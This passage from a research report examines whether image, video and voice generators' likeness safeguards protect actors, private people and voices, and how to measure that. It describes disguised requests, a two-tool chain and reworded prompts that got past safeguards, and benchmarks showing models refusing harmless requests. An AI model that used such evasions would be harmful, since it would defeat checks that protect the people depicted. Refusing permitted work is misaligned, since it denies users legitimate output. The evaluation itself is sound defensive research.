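An operator would have to choose a much stricter threshold and accept more missed clones. Names are easier to list, but a user who uploads a recording doesn't have to type a name.

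The opposite approach is to approve a few voices and block everything else. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could speak. During testing, the model had occasionally imitated the user's voice by accident. OpenAI added a classifier that compared the model's speech with the chosen preset voice as it spoke, and stopped the output if the two didn't match. Willison (2024) quotes the company's claim that the classifier caught "100% of meaningful deviations" in internal tests. All Things How gives its precision as 0.96 in English, meaning about 4% of the voices it flagged were acceptable.

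OpenAI's check for unauthorised voices is the best candidate for a safeguard that carries over between real people and characters. It should block a cartoon character's voice just as well as a private person's, without a recording of either, because it only has to recognise the preset voice. But the preset voice can itself cause trouble. Scarlett Johansson's lawyers contacted OpenAI about an assistant voice that the company had chosen to release.

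A video generator can't rely on one preset voice, because a scene with six people needs six voices. It could use a bank of invented voices, but these can also resemble real people. Kato generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without basing them on any real person. At the balanced threshold, the specialised speaker model matched 12% of them to an actor on the list, and the general model matched 17%. The two models never matched the same voice, which suggests coincidence more than copying.

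Researchers have also tried to remove voices from the generator. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes itself as the first work to do this for systems that clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Deleting a person's recordings from the training data isn't enough, because these systems can clone voices that were never in it. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026), Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues suppressed up to 15 speakers, far fewer than the hundred celebrities that researchers have erased from image models. In the worst cases, the speaker's identity still leaked through.

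*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a method that avoids retraining by steering the model's internal signals away from a chosen speaker as it generates speech. The method also works for people who weren't in the training data, so it could protect a private person, but as with faces, that person has to know about the service and opt out.

### When a character's voice is an actor's

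Idina Menzel is the English voice of Elsa, the queen in Disney's *Frozen*. A picture of Elsa doesn't show Menzel's likeness, but a good imitation of Elsa's English voice also imitates Menzel, a living person.

Disney's agreement with OpenAI covered more than 200 "animated, masked and creature characters" but no "talent likenesses or voices", according to Disney. A user could have made a licensed video of Elsa, but the agreement gave OpenAI no right to use the voice of Idina Menzel, the actor who plays her. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it would monitor how the companies carried out the deal, according to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025). The deal has since collapsed, so nobody can check how Sora would have voiced Elsa.

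A filter that blocks pictures of Elsa would incidentally protect Menzel's voice whenever the two appear together. Conversely, when Sora let through the *American Dad* cartoon in 404 Media's clip, it probably also let through an imitation of Seth MacFarlane, the show's co-creator, who voices the lead character. But a picture filter doesn't help if the user gives the same voice to an original cartoon fox.

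A voice filter built for the character might protect the actor more broadly. If its reference recordings come from *Frozen*, it could also recognise Menzel in a fake interview, provided that she sounds similar in both, which is a lot to assume. Kato cites an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which ten voice actors each performed five character styles. A standard speaker model had an equal error rate (the rate at which missed and false matches are equally common) of 2.6% when two recordings used the same style and 25% when the styles differed.

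So an operator may need separate recordings of an actor's natural voice and of each character. Kato tried storing several samples per actor, but this caught no more clones from a second speech system than storing one average of the samples. A character can also have several voices. Different actors dub Elsa into other languages, so a filter for Menzel's voice would miss most of them.

### A blocked face with an unblocked voice

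Seedance 2.5 accepts audio clips as well as pictures and video. A rule against real faces in uploads, like the one in CapCut, wouldn't stop a user from uploading a neighbour's voice and giving it to an invented character. ByteDance may check voices separately, but the published accounts of the rule don't mention it. Changing the faces in the clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt that caused the original outcry would not have removed their voices, which the clip also used, according to the OECD's *Hollywood Outrage Over AI-Generated Video Using Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt's Likenesses*.

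A video can also combine a real person's face with an invented voice. HeyGen, which makes talking videos, can design a voice to suit a picture of somebody. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes the result as a creative choice, not a recovery of the person's real voice. The company requires verified consent from the speaker to clone a real voice. A voice check would correctly find no match in a video with a designed voice, even if nobody had asked the person in the picture for permission.

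A service can get consent for a person's face and voice in one step, as Google does for its avatars. This works for people who want an avatar, but a service that also accepts uploaded pictures and recordings still has to check each upload.

No published study appears to have tested faces, voices and characters together. Hoag and colleagues tested only still pictures, while Kato and Tang and Groh tested only sound. It is therefore unknown how often a video service that refuses to generate an actor's face would still generate the actor's voice, or whether a service that blocks pictures of Elsa would also refuse to imitate her voice alone.

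## Do they stop a real person from being shown committing an invented crime?

They sometimes do, but mostly by blocking the person altogether. A system that allows a real person to appear needs another safeguard to avoid showing them committing an invented crime, because a character filter doesn't prevent that.

To protect a character such as Wonder Woman, a company only has to work out whether she is in the picture. If she is, and her owner hasn't licensed her, it makes no difference what she is doing. Identifying a fabricated act also requires knowing what the person really did. A service might reasonably let a user animate a photograph of a neighbour, and let a screenwriter generate a shoplifting scene. A clip of the neighbour shoplifting does harm because it combines the two and she never stole anything. If a court had convicted her of that theft, the same frames could be a fair reconstruction.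 Defamation law depends on the same falsehood, but a filter has only the request and the frames from which to detect it.

### Two working filters and a gap

Suppose a system has an identity filter that blocks 300 celebrities and a violence filter that blocks weapons, blood and fighting. A user uploads a photo of a local pharmacist and asks for a clip of her stealing a phone from a shop.

| Scene | Identity filter | Violence filter | Result |
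|---|---|---|---|
| A listed film star buys milk | Blocks | Allows | Blocked |
| An invented man stabs someone | Allows | Blocks | Blocked |
| An invented man steals a phone | Allows | Allows | Generated |
| The pharmacist buys milk | Allows | Allows | Generated |
| The pharmacist steals a phone | Allows | Allows | Generated |

Both filters have done their jobs, and more accurate versions of them would give the same result. Let $I(p)$ be 1 if the first filter blocks person $p$, and let $A(a)$ be 1 if the second blocks act $a$. The system blocks a scene whenever either filter does:

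$$\text{block}(p,a) = \max\bigl(I(p),\,A(a)\bigr)$$

If the system may show the pharmacist buying milk, $I$ is 0 for her. If it may show an invented man stealing a phone, $A$ is 0 for theft. The maximum of $I$ and $A$ is then 0 for a clip of the pharmacist stealing a phone, so the system has to generate it. With filters of this kind, the operator can block that clip only by blocking every picture of her or every theft by anyone. Filters like those that Zhang and colleagues tested can catch many theft scenes, but they would also stop the screenwriter.

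### Judging the person and the act together

A joint rule avoids this. Let $R(p)$ be 1 if the person is real and $C(a)$ be 1 if the act is a crime:

$$\text{block}(p,a) = R(p) \times C(a)$$

The product is 1 only when both factors are 1, so this rule blocks only the last of the five scenes in the table. A guard model could apply it, because it can check the request, the upload and the finished picture together. The model wouldn't have to identify the pharmacist, because her face came from a photograph and the operator can treat it as real. The rule can't help if someone generates an invented thief and later posts the clip with the pharmacist's name in the caption.

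The best direct evidence for a joint rule comes from *PC²* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a study of real politicians in fabricated or politically charged scenes. The researchers obtained 207 such pictures by disguising their requests, and added 207 harmless pictures of politicians for comparison. LlavaGuard, an open guard model, flagged 33 of the 207 fabricated or charged pictures under its ordinary policy. It reacted mainly to objects such as flags and tanks, and it described a politician giving a Nazi salute as a person in a suit waving.

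The researchers then added a category to the policy for political figures in sensitive contexts. Without any retraining, LlavaGuard flagged 99 of the 207 pictures (48%, up from 16%). It put 84 of them in the new category and wrongly flagged only one harmless picture. Telling a guard model to look for this combination therefore helps a lot, but LlavaGuard still missed more than half of the pictures. It often failed to recognise heads of state, and a rule about real people doesn't help when the model identifies someone only as "a man in a suit".

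Choi and colleagues also added a text check that translated each disguised request into a single language before generation. Together, the text check and the guard model blocked 212 of 240 disguised requests. The guard model blocked only 16 of these, because it checked only the pictures from the 44 requests that the text check had missed.

An operator could instead set stricter limits for any scene with a real person in it. OpenAI told Rubinson and Chomnalez in October 2025 that it applied "extra safety guardrails" to every Sora video with a cameo, the feature that lets people lend out their likeness. Under such limits, a system that normally blocks only graphic violence might also block arrests, theft or drunkenness when the face is real. These limits are easier to apply than a precise rule about false accusations, but they would also block a comic bank heist video that a man makes of himself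 for his birthday party.

A consent gate could leave that choice to him. He might let friends show him dancing but not breaking the law, or allow only the heist. Sora 2's best-known crime clip shows what happens when consent covers only who may use a face.

### Mario and Sam Altman as criminals

In Sora 2's first days, users made fake police bodycam footage of SpongeBob and Super Mario speeding away from traffic stops, TheWrap reported. Other users made videos of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stealing. The most famous one imitates security footage and shows him stealing graphics processors from a Target store. Its maker, Sora developer Gabriel Petersson, said it was the most-liked video in the app, according to PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025).

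Nobody would believe that Mario had really fled from the police, and Nintendo could object to a clip of him even if it showed no crime. OpenAI's later block on characters could therefore remove these clips without detecting a crime. It would not have stopped the clip of Altman at Target. It might have stopped another clip that 404 Media described, in which Altman throws Pikachus on a grill, but only because Pikachu is a protected character.

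Altman's clip passed Sora's consent gate. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo (2025) that he had made his likeness available for anyone to play with. This was Sora's widest setting, but choosing it didn't mean he had approved any particular scene. Published accounts don't suggest that he approved the theft scene before Petersson made the clip, although he could have removed the clip from Sora afterwards.

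Altman later said he had expected people to make their cameos either public or private, and hadn't foreseen that some would want a public cameo but object to offensive content (Creative Bloq, 2025). Sora's optional stricter setting helped only people who anticipated the problem. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* jokes about withdrawing permission after "too many videos of yourself fleeing police". By then other people may have copies, and Gizmodo points out that deleting a video from Sora doesn't delete exported copies. A default ban on showing real people committing crimes, which users could lift for their own likeness, would have allowed Altman's joke and protected people who hadn't thought about the setting.

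### Tests with real people in false scenes

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often image tools will show a named person committing an ordinary crime such as theft. Most tests use false political scenes instead. An early test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) included a request for a photo of Donald Trump sitting sadly in a jail cell, according to Raw Story's *AI tools still permitting political disinformation creation, NGO warns* (2024). In CCDH's *Fake Image Factories*, four image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases across 40 prompts.

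Later tests differ in whether they name real people. In October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez prompted Sora 2 with twenty false news claims, leaving out claims about named officials because Sora was supposed to block public figures. That month, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest (CJR, *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, 2025).

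For *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson tested Google's Nano Banana Pro on thirty false claims in December 2025. Nine of the prompts included public figures. Choi and colleagues wrote 240 undisguised requests about 36 political figures. About half paired a politician with an object or gesture, such as an extremist flag, and the rest paired one with a sensitive slogan.

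| Test | Generator | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinson and Chomnalez | Sora 2 | False claims without named officials | 16 of 20 produced |
| CJR | Grok | Named people at a protest | All 15 allowed |
| CJR | Meta AI | Named people at a protest | All but Taylor Swift allowed |
| CJR | ChatGPT (4o) | Named people at a protest | About half allowed |
| CJR | Sora 2 | Named people at a protest | None without a tagged cameo |
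| Chomnalez and Rubinson | Nano Banana Pro | False claims with public figures | 9 of 9 produced |
| Choi and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) | Politicians with sensitive objects or slogans | 0 of 240 produced |
| Choi and colleagues | Nano Banana Pro | Politicians with sensitive objects or slogans | 77% of 240 produced |

Sora 2 behaved much like the system with two filters. It made a video of an unnamed Moldovan election official destroying ballots, which is a crime, but refused requests that named Volodymyr Zelensky. It apparently relied mostly on its identity filter, so people the filter didn't recognise would have had little protection from a false accusation.

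Relaxing an identity filter can leave little to stop a model from putting real people in invented scenes, as happened with Google's models. The original Nano Banana wouldn't draw 14 of the 36 politicians, while Nano Banana Pro would draw all of them. Nano Banana Pro also produced 66% of the pictures with objects or gestures and 87% of those with slogans. In Chomnalez and Rubinson's test, it showed the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., at a government podium making a false announcement about Tylenol and autism.

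ChatGPT would also draw all 36 politicians, yet it blocked all 240 requests, so it was evidently applying some rule beyond a list of names. It might refuse an extremist flag no matter who holds it, but that is less likely for a slogan such as "Crimea is Ukraine". Choi and colleagues didn't run the same scenes with invented people, which would have shown whether the refusals depended on the person being real.

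A joint rule that checks only the prompt would also miss people the user never asked for. Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Nano Banana Pro for an MSNBC broadcast of a false story without naming a presenter, and the model added a real one, Nicolle Wallace. In another picture, the model attributed an invented post to the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel and supplied her name itself. The system would have to check the finished picture to catch either case.

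In autumn 2026, the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reran its spring tests on six image generators. Only one company showed real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). That company was presumably OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had sometimes made before.

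Yet in the same month, OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). In December, it readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026).

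NewsGuard sells services to AI companies, so it has some interest in finding failures, but both sets of results can be right. The Brennan Center's examples are fake government documents and invented people stuffing ballot boxes, while NewsGuard's requests concerned real candidates. A rule against pictures of election fraud may not cover a smear against a named politician. The testers may also have used different versions of the generator.

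Some systems remove the incriminating detail instead of refusing the request. When Ahmed's team asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail. The team then gave that picture to Gemini, which added the ballots. Neither company's safeguard covered the whole process. A real person's face could presumably stay recognizable through the same two steps, although Ahmed's example doesn't include one.

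### Satire, news and drama

A strict joint rule would have blocked the clip of Altman stealing from Target, which many people would call satire. PC Gamer, in *Apparently the most popular clip on OpenAI's new AI video app Sora* (2025), found the joke funny because it mimics the company's enormous demand for chips. In another clip, Altman steals art from the film-maker Hayao Miyazaki at Studio Ghibli. PetaPixel links it to the accusation that OpenAI built its models by infringing artists' rights. Both clips use an invented crime to criticise something the company really does. Altman had agreed to let people use his face, but satirists can't expect the same from most of their targets.

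Politicians use invented scenes of one another too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has posted AI videos of a cartoonishly oafish JD Vance, according to CJR. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes harsher campaign ads, with defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game containing a "Death to America" card. A generator's filter would have to distinguish the jokes from the scenes likely to deceive voters.

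News and drama raise a different problem because the crime may be real. A documentary might reconstruct a robbery that led to a conviction. A film about a miscarriage of justice might show an innocent man committing the crime as prosecutors described it, then show what really happened. A guard model would need to establish the facts of the case and the purpose of the scene, which LlavaGuard couldn't do even with its new policy. It treated slogans about disputed territory as statements of fact and couldn't determine whether the politician in the picture held that view.

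There is little evidence that current safeguards wrongly block satire of real people. In *AI-Dictatorship*, Bryxí (2026) complains that five models refused to draw Elon Musk with a damaged prefrontal cortex, a condition sometimes associated with antisocial personality disorder. Bryxí considers this satire and accepts that Musk very likely doesn't have the disorder. But one columnist's request for one picture is weak evidence about satire in general, and a company could have reasons to refuse false medical claims about a real person.

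Better figures exist for other harmless requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of all requests and 44% of prompts about race. Some of those prompts were neutral, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of all requests. But in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of tools for interactive stories, it refused a harmless request for a map of an escape from a mental hospital.

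*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of wrongful refusals, includes fictional crimes, such as a video game in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes. None of these results measures how often generators refuse satire, drama or news about real people. LlavaGuard's single false alarm does not measure it either, because the harmless pictures in that test showed politicians in ordinary settings. A researcher could measure it with pairs of requests that put the same politician in the same crime, one clearly a joke and the other made to look like evidence.

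ChatGPT's cartoons are one possible compromise. A drawing of a senator robbing a bank can still make a political point, and few people would mistake it for security footage. The joke about Altman would be less funny as a cartoon, since much of its humour comes from looking like a real recording. A cartoon would also help the pharmacist less. Her customers might not believe she had stolen anything, but they could still recognise her, and she has no public role that would make her a fair target.

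## How can one measure how broadly a safeguard holds?

To test directly whether a character safeguard also protects real people, a researcher has to know what went into the safeguard, be able to switch it on and off, and send requests that differ only in whom or what they show. Commercial services allow only the last of these, so an open model is the best place to start.

### Training on characters alone

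Suppose a researcher trains an output classifier to block 150 characters, using blocked examples that include no actors, private people, voices or crimes. The researcher should also hold out another 50 characters for testing. If the classifier misses those 50, it has learned only a list of characters, and we should hardly expect it to catch actors.

The training pictures labelled as harmless also affect the result. If they include portraits, the classifier learns to let faces through and may miss actors for that reason alone. If they show only landscapes and furniture, it may block any picture with a person in it. The researcher can train one version of the classifier on each set and report both results.

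A guard model needs a different control, because it learned about celebrities before anyone gave it a policy. The researcher can run it once with a policy that protects only characters and once with no rule about characters or people. If it blocks actors equally often both times, the character rule hasn't added any protection for actors.

Held-out tests on other kinds of content have had mixed results. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a text classifier retrained without four randomly chosen risk topics. On three of the four, it did about as well as a version trained on all topics. *PromptSafe* reports similar success for pictures. But *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most existing guard models, including some that did well on general benchmarks, struggled on a test with more detailed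 categories, and some had F1 scores below 30%. The guard models that Song and colleagues trained also did worse on held-out policies.

The result probably depends on how closely the held-out category resembles the training material, so a researcher should choose the held-out categories before seeing any scores. Training a second safeguard on actors and testing it on characters is also useful, since transfer can be stronger in one direction.

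### Matching the requests

Each request should have a counterpart in every other category, with the same setting, length and visual style. If the character requests describe battles and the actor requests describe picnics, a difference in refusals may come from the violence. Each request should also be paired with a harmless one that the safeguard should allow.

| Category | Request | Harmless partner |
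|---|---|---|
| Character | Wonder Woman buys bread | An invented superhero buys bread |
| Actor | A named actor buys bread | An invented person buys bread |
| Private person | A volunteer, from a photograph, buys bread | An invented face, from a picture, buys bread |
| Voice | A volunteer's voice reads a recipe | An invented voice reads the same recipe |
| Fabricated act | The volunteer steals bread | An invented person steals bread |

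The private people must be volunteers who have agreed to the test, including the theft scene. Because their requests need a photograph, the researcher should also upload pictures of some characters and actors. Otherwise a rule against uploaded faces could be mistaken for special protection for private people.

Fame needs matching too. An unknown comic character is a better counterpart to a little-known actor than Wonder Woman is.

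For fabricated acts, the researcher has to separate the effect of the person from the effect of the crime. Suppose a system refuses 5% of requests for the volunteer buying bread and 10% of those for an invented thief. If two independent filters cause these refusals, together they should refuse

$$1 - (1-0.05)(1-0.10) = 14.5\%$$

of requests for the volunteer stealing bread. A refusal rate near 80% would suggest that the system judges the person and the act together. A rate near 15% would give no sign of that.

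### Switching the safeguard off

Running every request without the safeguard shows what the generator can draw. Otherwise, a tester might credit a filter when the model simply draws the requested content badly. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models this way. Without a safeguard, PixArt produced explicit pornography for 21% of the relevant prompts, compared with 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion's rate with its nudity filter was 17%, so PixArt without a filter looks nearly as safe.

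To test a filter around the model, a researcher can generate and save each picture once, then check whether the filter would have blocked the request or the picture. This way, the results with and without the filter come from exactly the same pictures. Erasure changes the pictures, so the researcher has to generate them again with the edited model, starting it from the same random noise as the original.

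Refusals, pictures without the protected subject and pictures with it need separate counts, as OpenAI's September 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 shows. For the larger of its two models, OpenAI reports these results:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
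| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Counting only blocks would make the political safeguards look about ten times weaker than the sexual ones, even though they let slightly fewer unsafe pictures through. But the column for safe pictures doesn't show why they were safe. The model may have avoided the unsafe subject or failed to draw it.

According to XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, Nano Banana Pro tends to change prompts to make the picture safer, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends either to block a request or to produce a highly toxic one. A researcher could count pictures in which the system replaced the subject as a fourth outcome, but only if the run without the safeguard shows that the model could have drawn the original subject.

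The harmless partners show how often the safeguard blocks legitimate requests. They should include hard cases, such as the lookalikes in *InGuard*, because requests that don't resemble protected content are easy to allow. InGuard's safeguard, which acts inside the generator, kept 97.9% to 98.8% of results safe across five models and reduced the disturbance to harmless requests by 57.5% to 73.5%, an improvement that a safety rate alone would not show.

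*OVERT* has 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. A similar set for likeness could include prompts about invented faces, licensed avatars and people who share a celebrity's first name.

### The transfer ratio

Let $r$ be the safeguard's relative reduction in the share of requests that produce the protected subject. The transfer ratio $T$ compares this reduction in the two categories:

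$$T = \frac{r_{\text{held-out}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the safeguard does nothing for the held-out category, and a ratio of 1 means that it helps both categories equally. The nudity filter that Zhang and colleagues tested has a ratio of about 0.005 for transfer from pornography to cartoon characters.

The ratio can mislead, as these invented results for a character filter show:

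| Filter and generator | Characters, off and on | Actors, off and on | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter detects costumes | 80%, 8% | 60%, 57% | 0.06 |
| Filter refuses everything | 80%, 0% | 60%, 0% | 1.00 |
| Filter barely works | 80%, 72% | 60%, 54% | 1.00 |
| Filter works, but generator rarely draws actors | 80%, 8% | 2%, 1% | 0.56 |

A filter that refuses everything gets a perfect ratio, so the refusal rate for harmless partners should appear beside it. A filter that barely works also gets a perfect ratio, because it's equally poor in both categories. When the original reduction is close to zero, a small random change can push the ratio far above 1 or below 0. In the last row, which has 100 requests, a single picture accounts for the whole reduction for actors.

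Even a sound ratio near 1 can hide an important difference. A filter that reduces pictures of characters by 99% and pictures of actors by 95% has a ratio of 0.96, but it lets through 5% of the actor pictures and only 1% of the character pictures. Reports should therefore give both reductions, and the rates behind them, along with the ratio.

### How many requests are enough?

In Sony AI's two galleries, the models refused 15 of 56 requests for Wonder Woman and 7 of 56 for Daniel Craig. With $p_1 = 15/56$, $p_2 = 7/56$ and $n = 56$, a rough 95% interval for the difference is

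$$p_1 - p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

This gives a difference of 14 percentage points, with an interval from about 0 to 29. The models may therefore have refused the two subjects at nearly the same rate or refused Wonder Woman far more often. About 470 independent requests per subject would narrow the interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate.

The 56 requests weren't independent, though. They came from four prompts, each sent to 14 models, and one prompt was a copy of another with a description added. The eleven commercial models came from five companies, and Hoag and colleagues suspect that a company's models may share filters. Related results usually contain less information than the same number of independent ones. But each model received both sets of prompts, which can make the comparison more precise because a model's general strictness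 affects its results for both subjects. The formula doesn't account for either effect.

A better method is to resample whole groups, keeping all the requests for each subject drawn. For a test with 100 characters and 100 actors, a computer would repeatedly draw 100 of each at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the transfer ratio each time. The spread of those ratios gives an interval for subjects of that kind. This wouldn't work with the two galleries, because they contain only one character and one actor.

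Tests that find no failures need caution too. Suppose that 300 independent requests produce no forbidden pictures. The highest failure rate $p$ that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

so $p$ is about 1%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the researcher would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

OpenAI's card reports that 0.00% of its extremism prompts led to an unsafe picture. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but all its percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39. If there were 39 prompts, the true rate for similar prompts could still be about 7%.

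Even a low failure rate can let through many harmful images when a tool is widely used. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 10,000 asked for a real person committing an invented crime, a safeguard that failed on 1% of those requests would let through 4,000 such images a week.

Making many comparisons can also produce chance findings. OpenAI compared its new models with the old one using McNemar tests, which count only the prompts whose outcome changed. This method also suits comparing results with the safeguard on and off, because both runs use the same requests. But OpenAI's tables contain 60 comparisons, and the company didn't adjust for that. Even if nothing had changed, we would expect as many as three to look significant by chance.

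### Correcting for the detector

With thousands of pictures, a researcher will probably use a model to detect the protected subjects. Its errors change the measured rate. Let $\theta$ be the true share of pictures with a protected subject. Let $s$ be the detector's sensitivity, the share of those pictures that it flags, and $c$ its specificity, the share of other pictures that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags, $a$, is then

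$$a = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{a + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language models that grade answers. In their example, a detector has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it's above. For a generator, the correction applies only to the pictures it delivers, because refused ones never reach the detector.

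To estimate $s$ and $c$, people have to label a sample of pictures. Let $m_1$ be the number they label as containing a protected subject, $m_0$ the number they label as not containing one, and $n$ the number of independent pictures in the main test. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

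When protected subjects are rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny, so the labels for pictures without a subject usually matter more. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, for example ten pictures of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), if 0.1% of items violate policy and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of the items it flags are acceptable.

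An insensitive detector causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that when such a detector finds no failures, the result sets no upper limit on the true failure rate without separate human labels. If those labels show that the detector catches one failure in five, and it finds none in 300 pictures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, rather than 1%.

### One correction for each category

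A detector may recognise Wonder Woman's costume more reliably than an actor's face. This invented example shows what can happen if a researcher measures its errors only on characters:

| | Characters | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| True share of pictures with the subject | 20% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Share that the detector flags | 23% | 16.5% |
| Corrected with each category's own error rates | 20% | 25% |
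| Corrected with the error rates for characters | 20% | 13% |

The safeguard protects real people less well, but the shared correction makes it look much better for them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal when comparing two language models on biology questions, where a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

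Fiedler recommends checking $s + c - 1$ separately for each group before trusting the comparison. A low value makes the corrected rate unstable, and if the values differ greatly between groups, the same correction can't be used for all of them.

Sony AI's detector fails the check for stability. Its published scores imply a sensitivity of about 0.86 and a specificity of about 0.52, so $s + c - 1$ is only 0.38. Dividing by that makes the uncertainty from the test pictures about 2.6 times as large.

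The correction also gives an impossible result for FLUX.1-dev, the open model that refused nothing. The detector flagged 4% of its results for long celebrity descriptions, which the correction converts to a true rate of −116%. At a specificity of 0.52, the detector should have flagged nearly half of the pictures even if they all showed strangers. Its error rates on the labelled pictures evidently don't apply to these portraits, so a researcher would have to label a sample of these portraits too.

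*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines the correction with resampling. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge similarity in 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of 82 scientific papers. They resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction. A test of safeguards could do the same with characters and people instead of papers.

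Correcting for a detector's errors may still not show whether two groups of model answers differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a corrected difference with an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points. More labels would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have assumed that the detector's error rates were the same for the answers being compared, unless people had labeled those answers.

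### Averages and determined users

An overall failure rate depends on how many requests each category contributes. If a safeguard fails on 1% of 900 character requests and 40% of 100 requests for private people, its overall failure rate is just 4.9%. In OpenAI's test, the overall rate was 1.09%, but the rate for wrongdoing was 2.86%. *Poly-Guard* (2025) also reports large differences between categories in tests of guard models, and suggests that developers have neglected some risks.

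Researchers should report the score for every category and highlight the weakest. When there are many small categories, the worst score may partly be bad luck, so researchers should test that category again with new requests.

A fixed set of prompts also makes a safeguard look safer than it is, because real users can try again. Suppose each new wording has a 2% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

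$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent. A user can learn from each refusal, which raises the chance that a later attempt succeeds, but a good filter may block every variation on the same idea.

In June 2026, the security company Mindgard got violent and sexually explicit images from ChatGPT with a slightly altered version of a widely used prompt. OpenAI then added safeguards against such requests, but the researchers said small changes to the prompt still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). If OpenAI had retested only the original prompt, it might have concluded that it had solved the problem.

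A fair test would give testers the same number of attempts for characters, actors and private people, and report how often they got past the safeguard after one, ten and fifty attempts. Testers should also keep some requests secret, since a developer can tune a filter to a public list. The attack tests on commercial video generators used as few as 20 prompts per category, and with so few, a measured rate of 50% could be wrong by about 22 percentage points either way.

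### What an error code can show

When a commercial service refuses a request to depict an actor, its general code for blocked content doesn't show which filter was responsible or whether a character safeguard was involved. Comparing requests that differ in one detail can narrow down the cause. If the service refuses to show an actor in a superhero's costume but allows the same actor in a raincoat, the costume probably caused the refusal. If it refuses the actor's name but accepts an uploaded photograph of the actor, it probably relies on the text. The tester should repeat each request and record the date, because a company can change its filters without notice.

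Google's Imagen has separate codes for celebrities and third-party content, which allow a more direct test. If a request for an actor in ordinary clothes returned the third-party content code, that would suggest a safeguard meant for studios' property had blocked a real person. The celebrity code would be harder to interpret, since the service might report only the first filter triggered.
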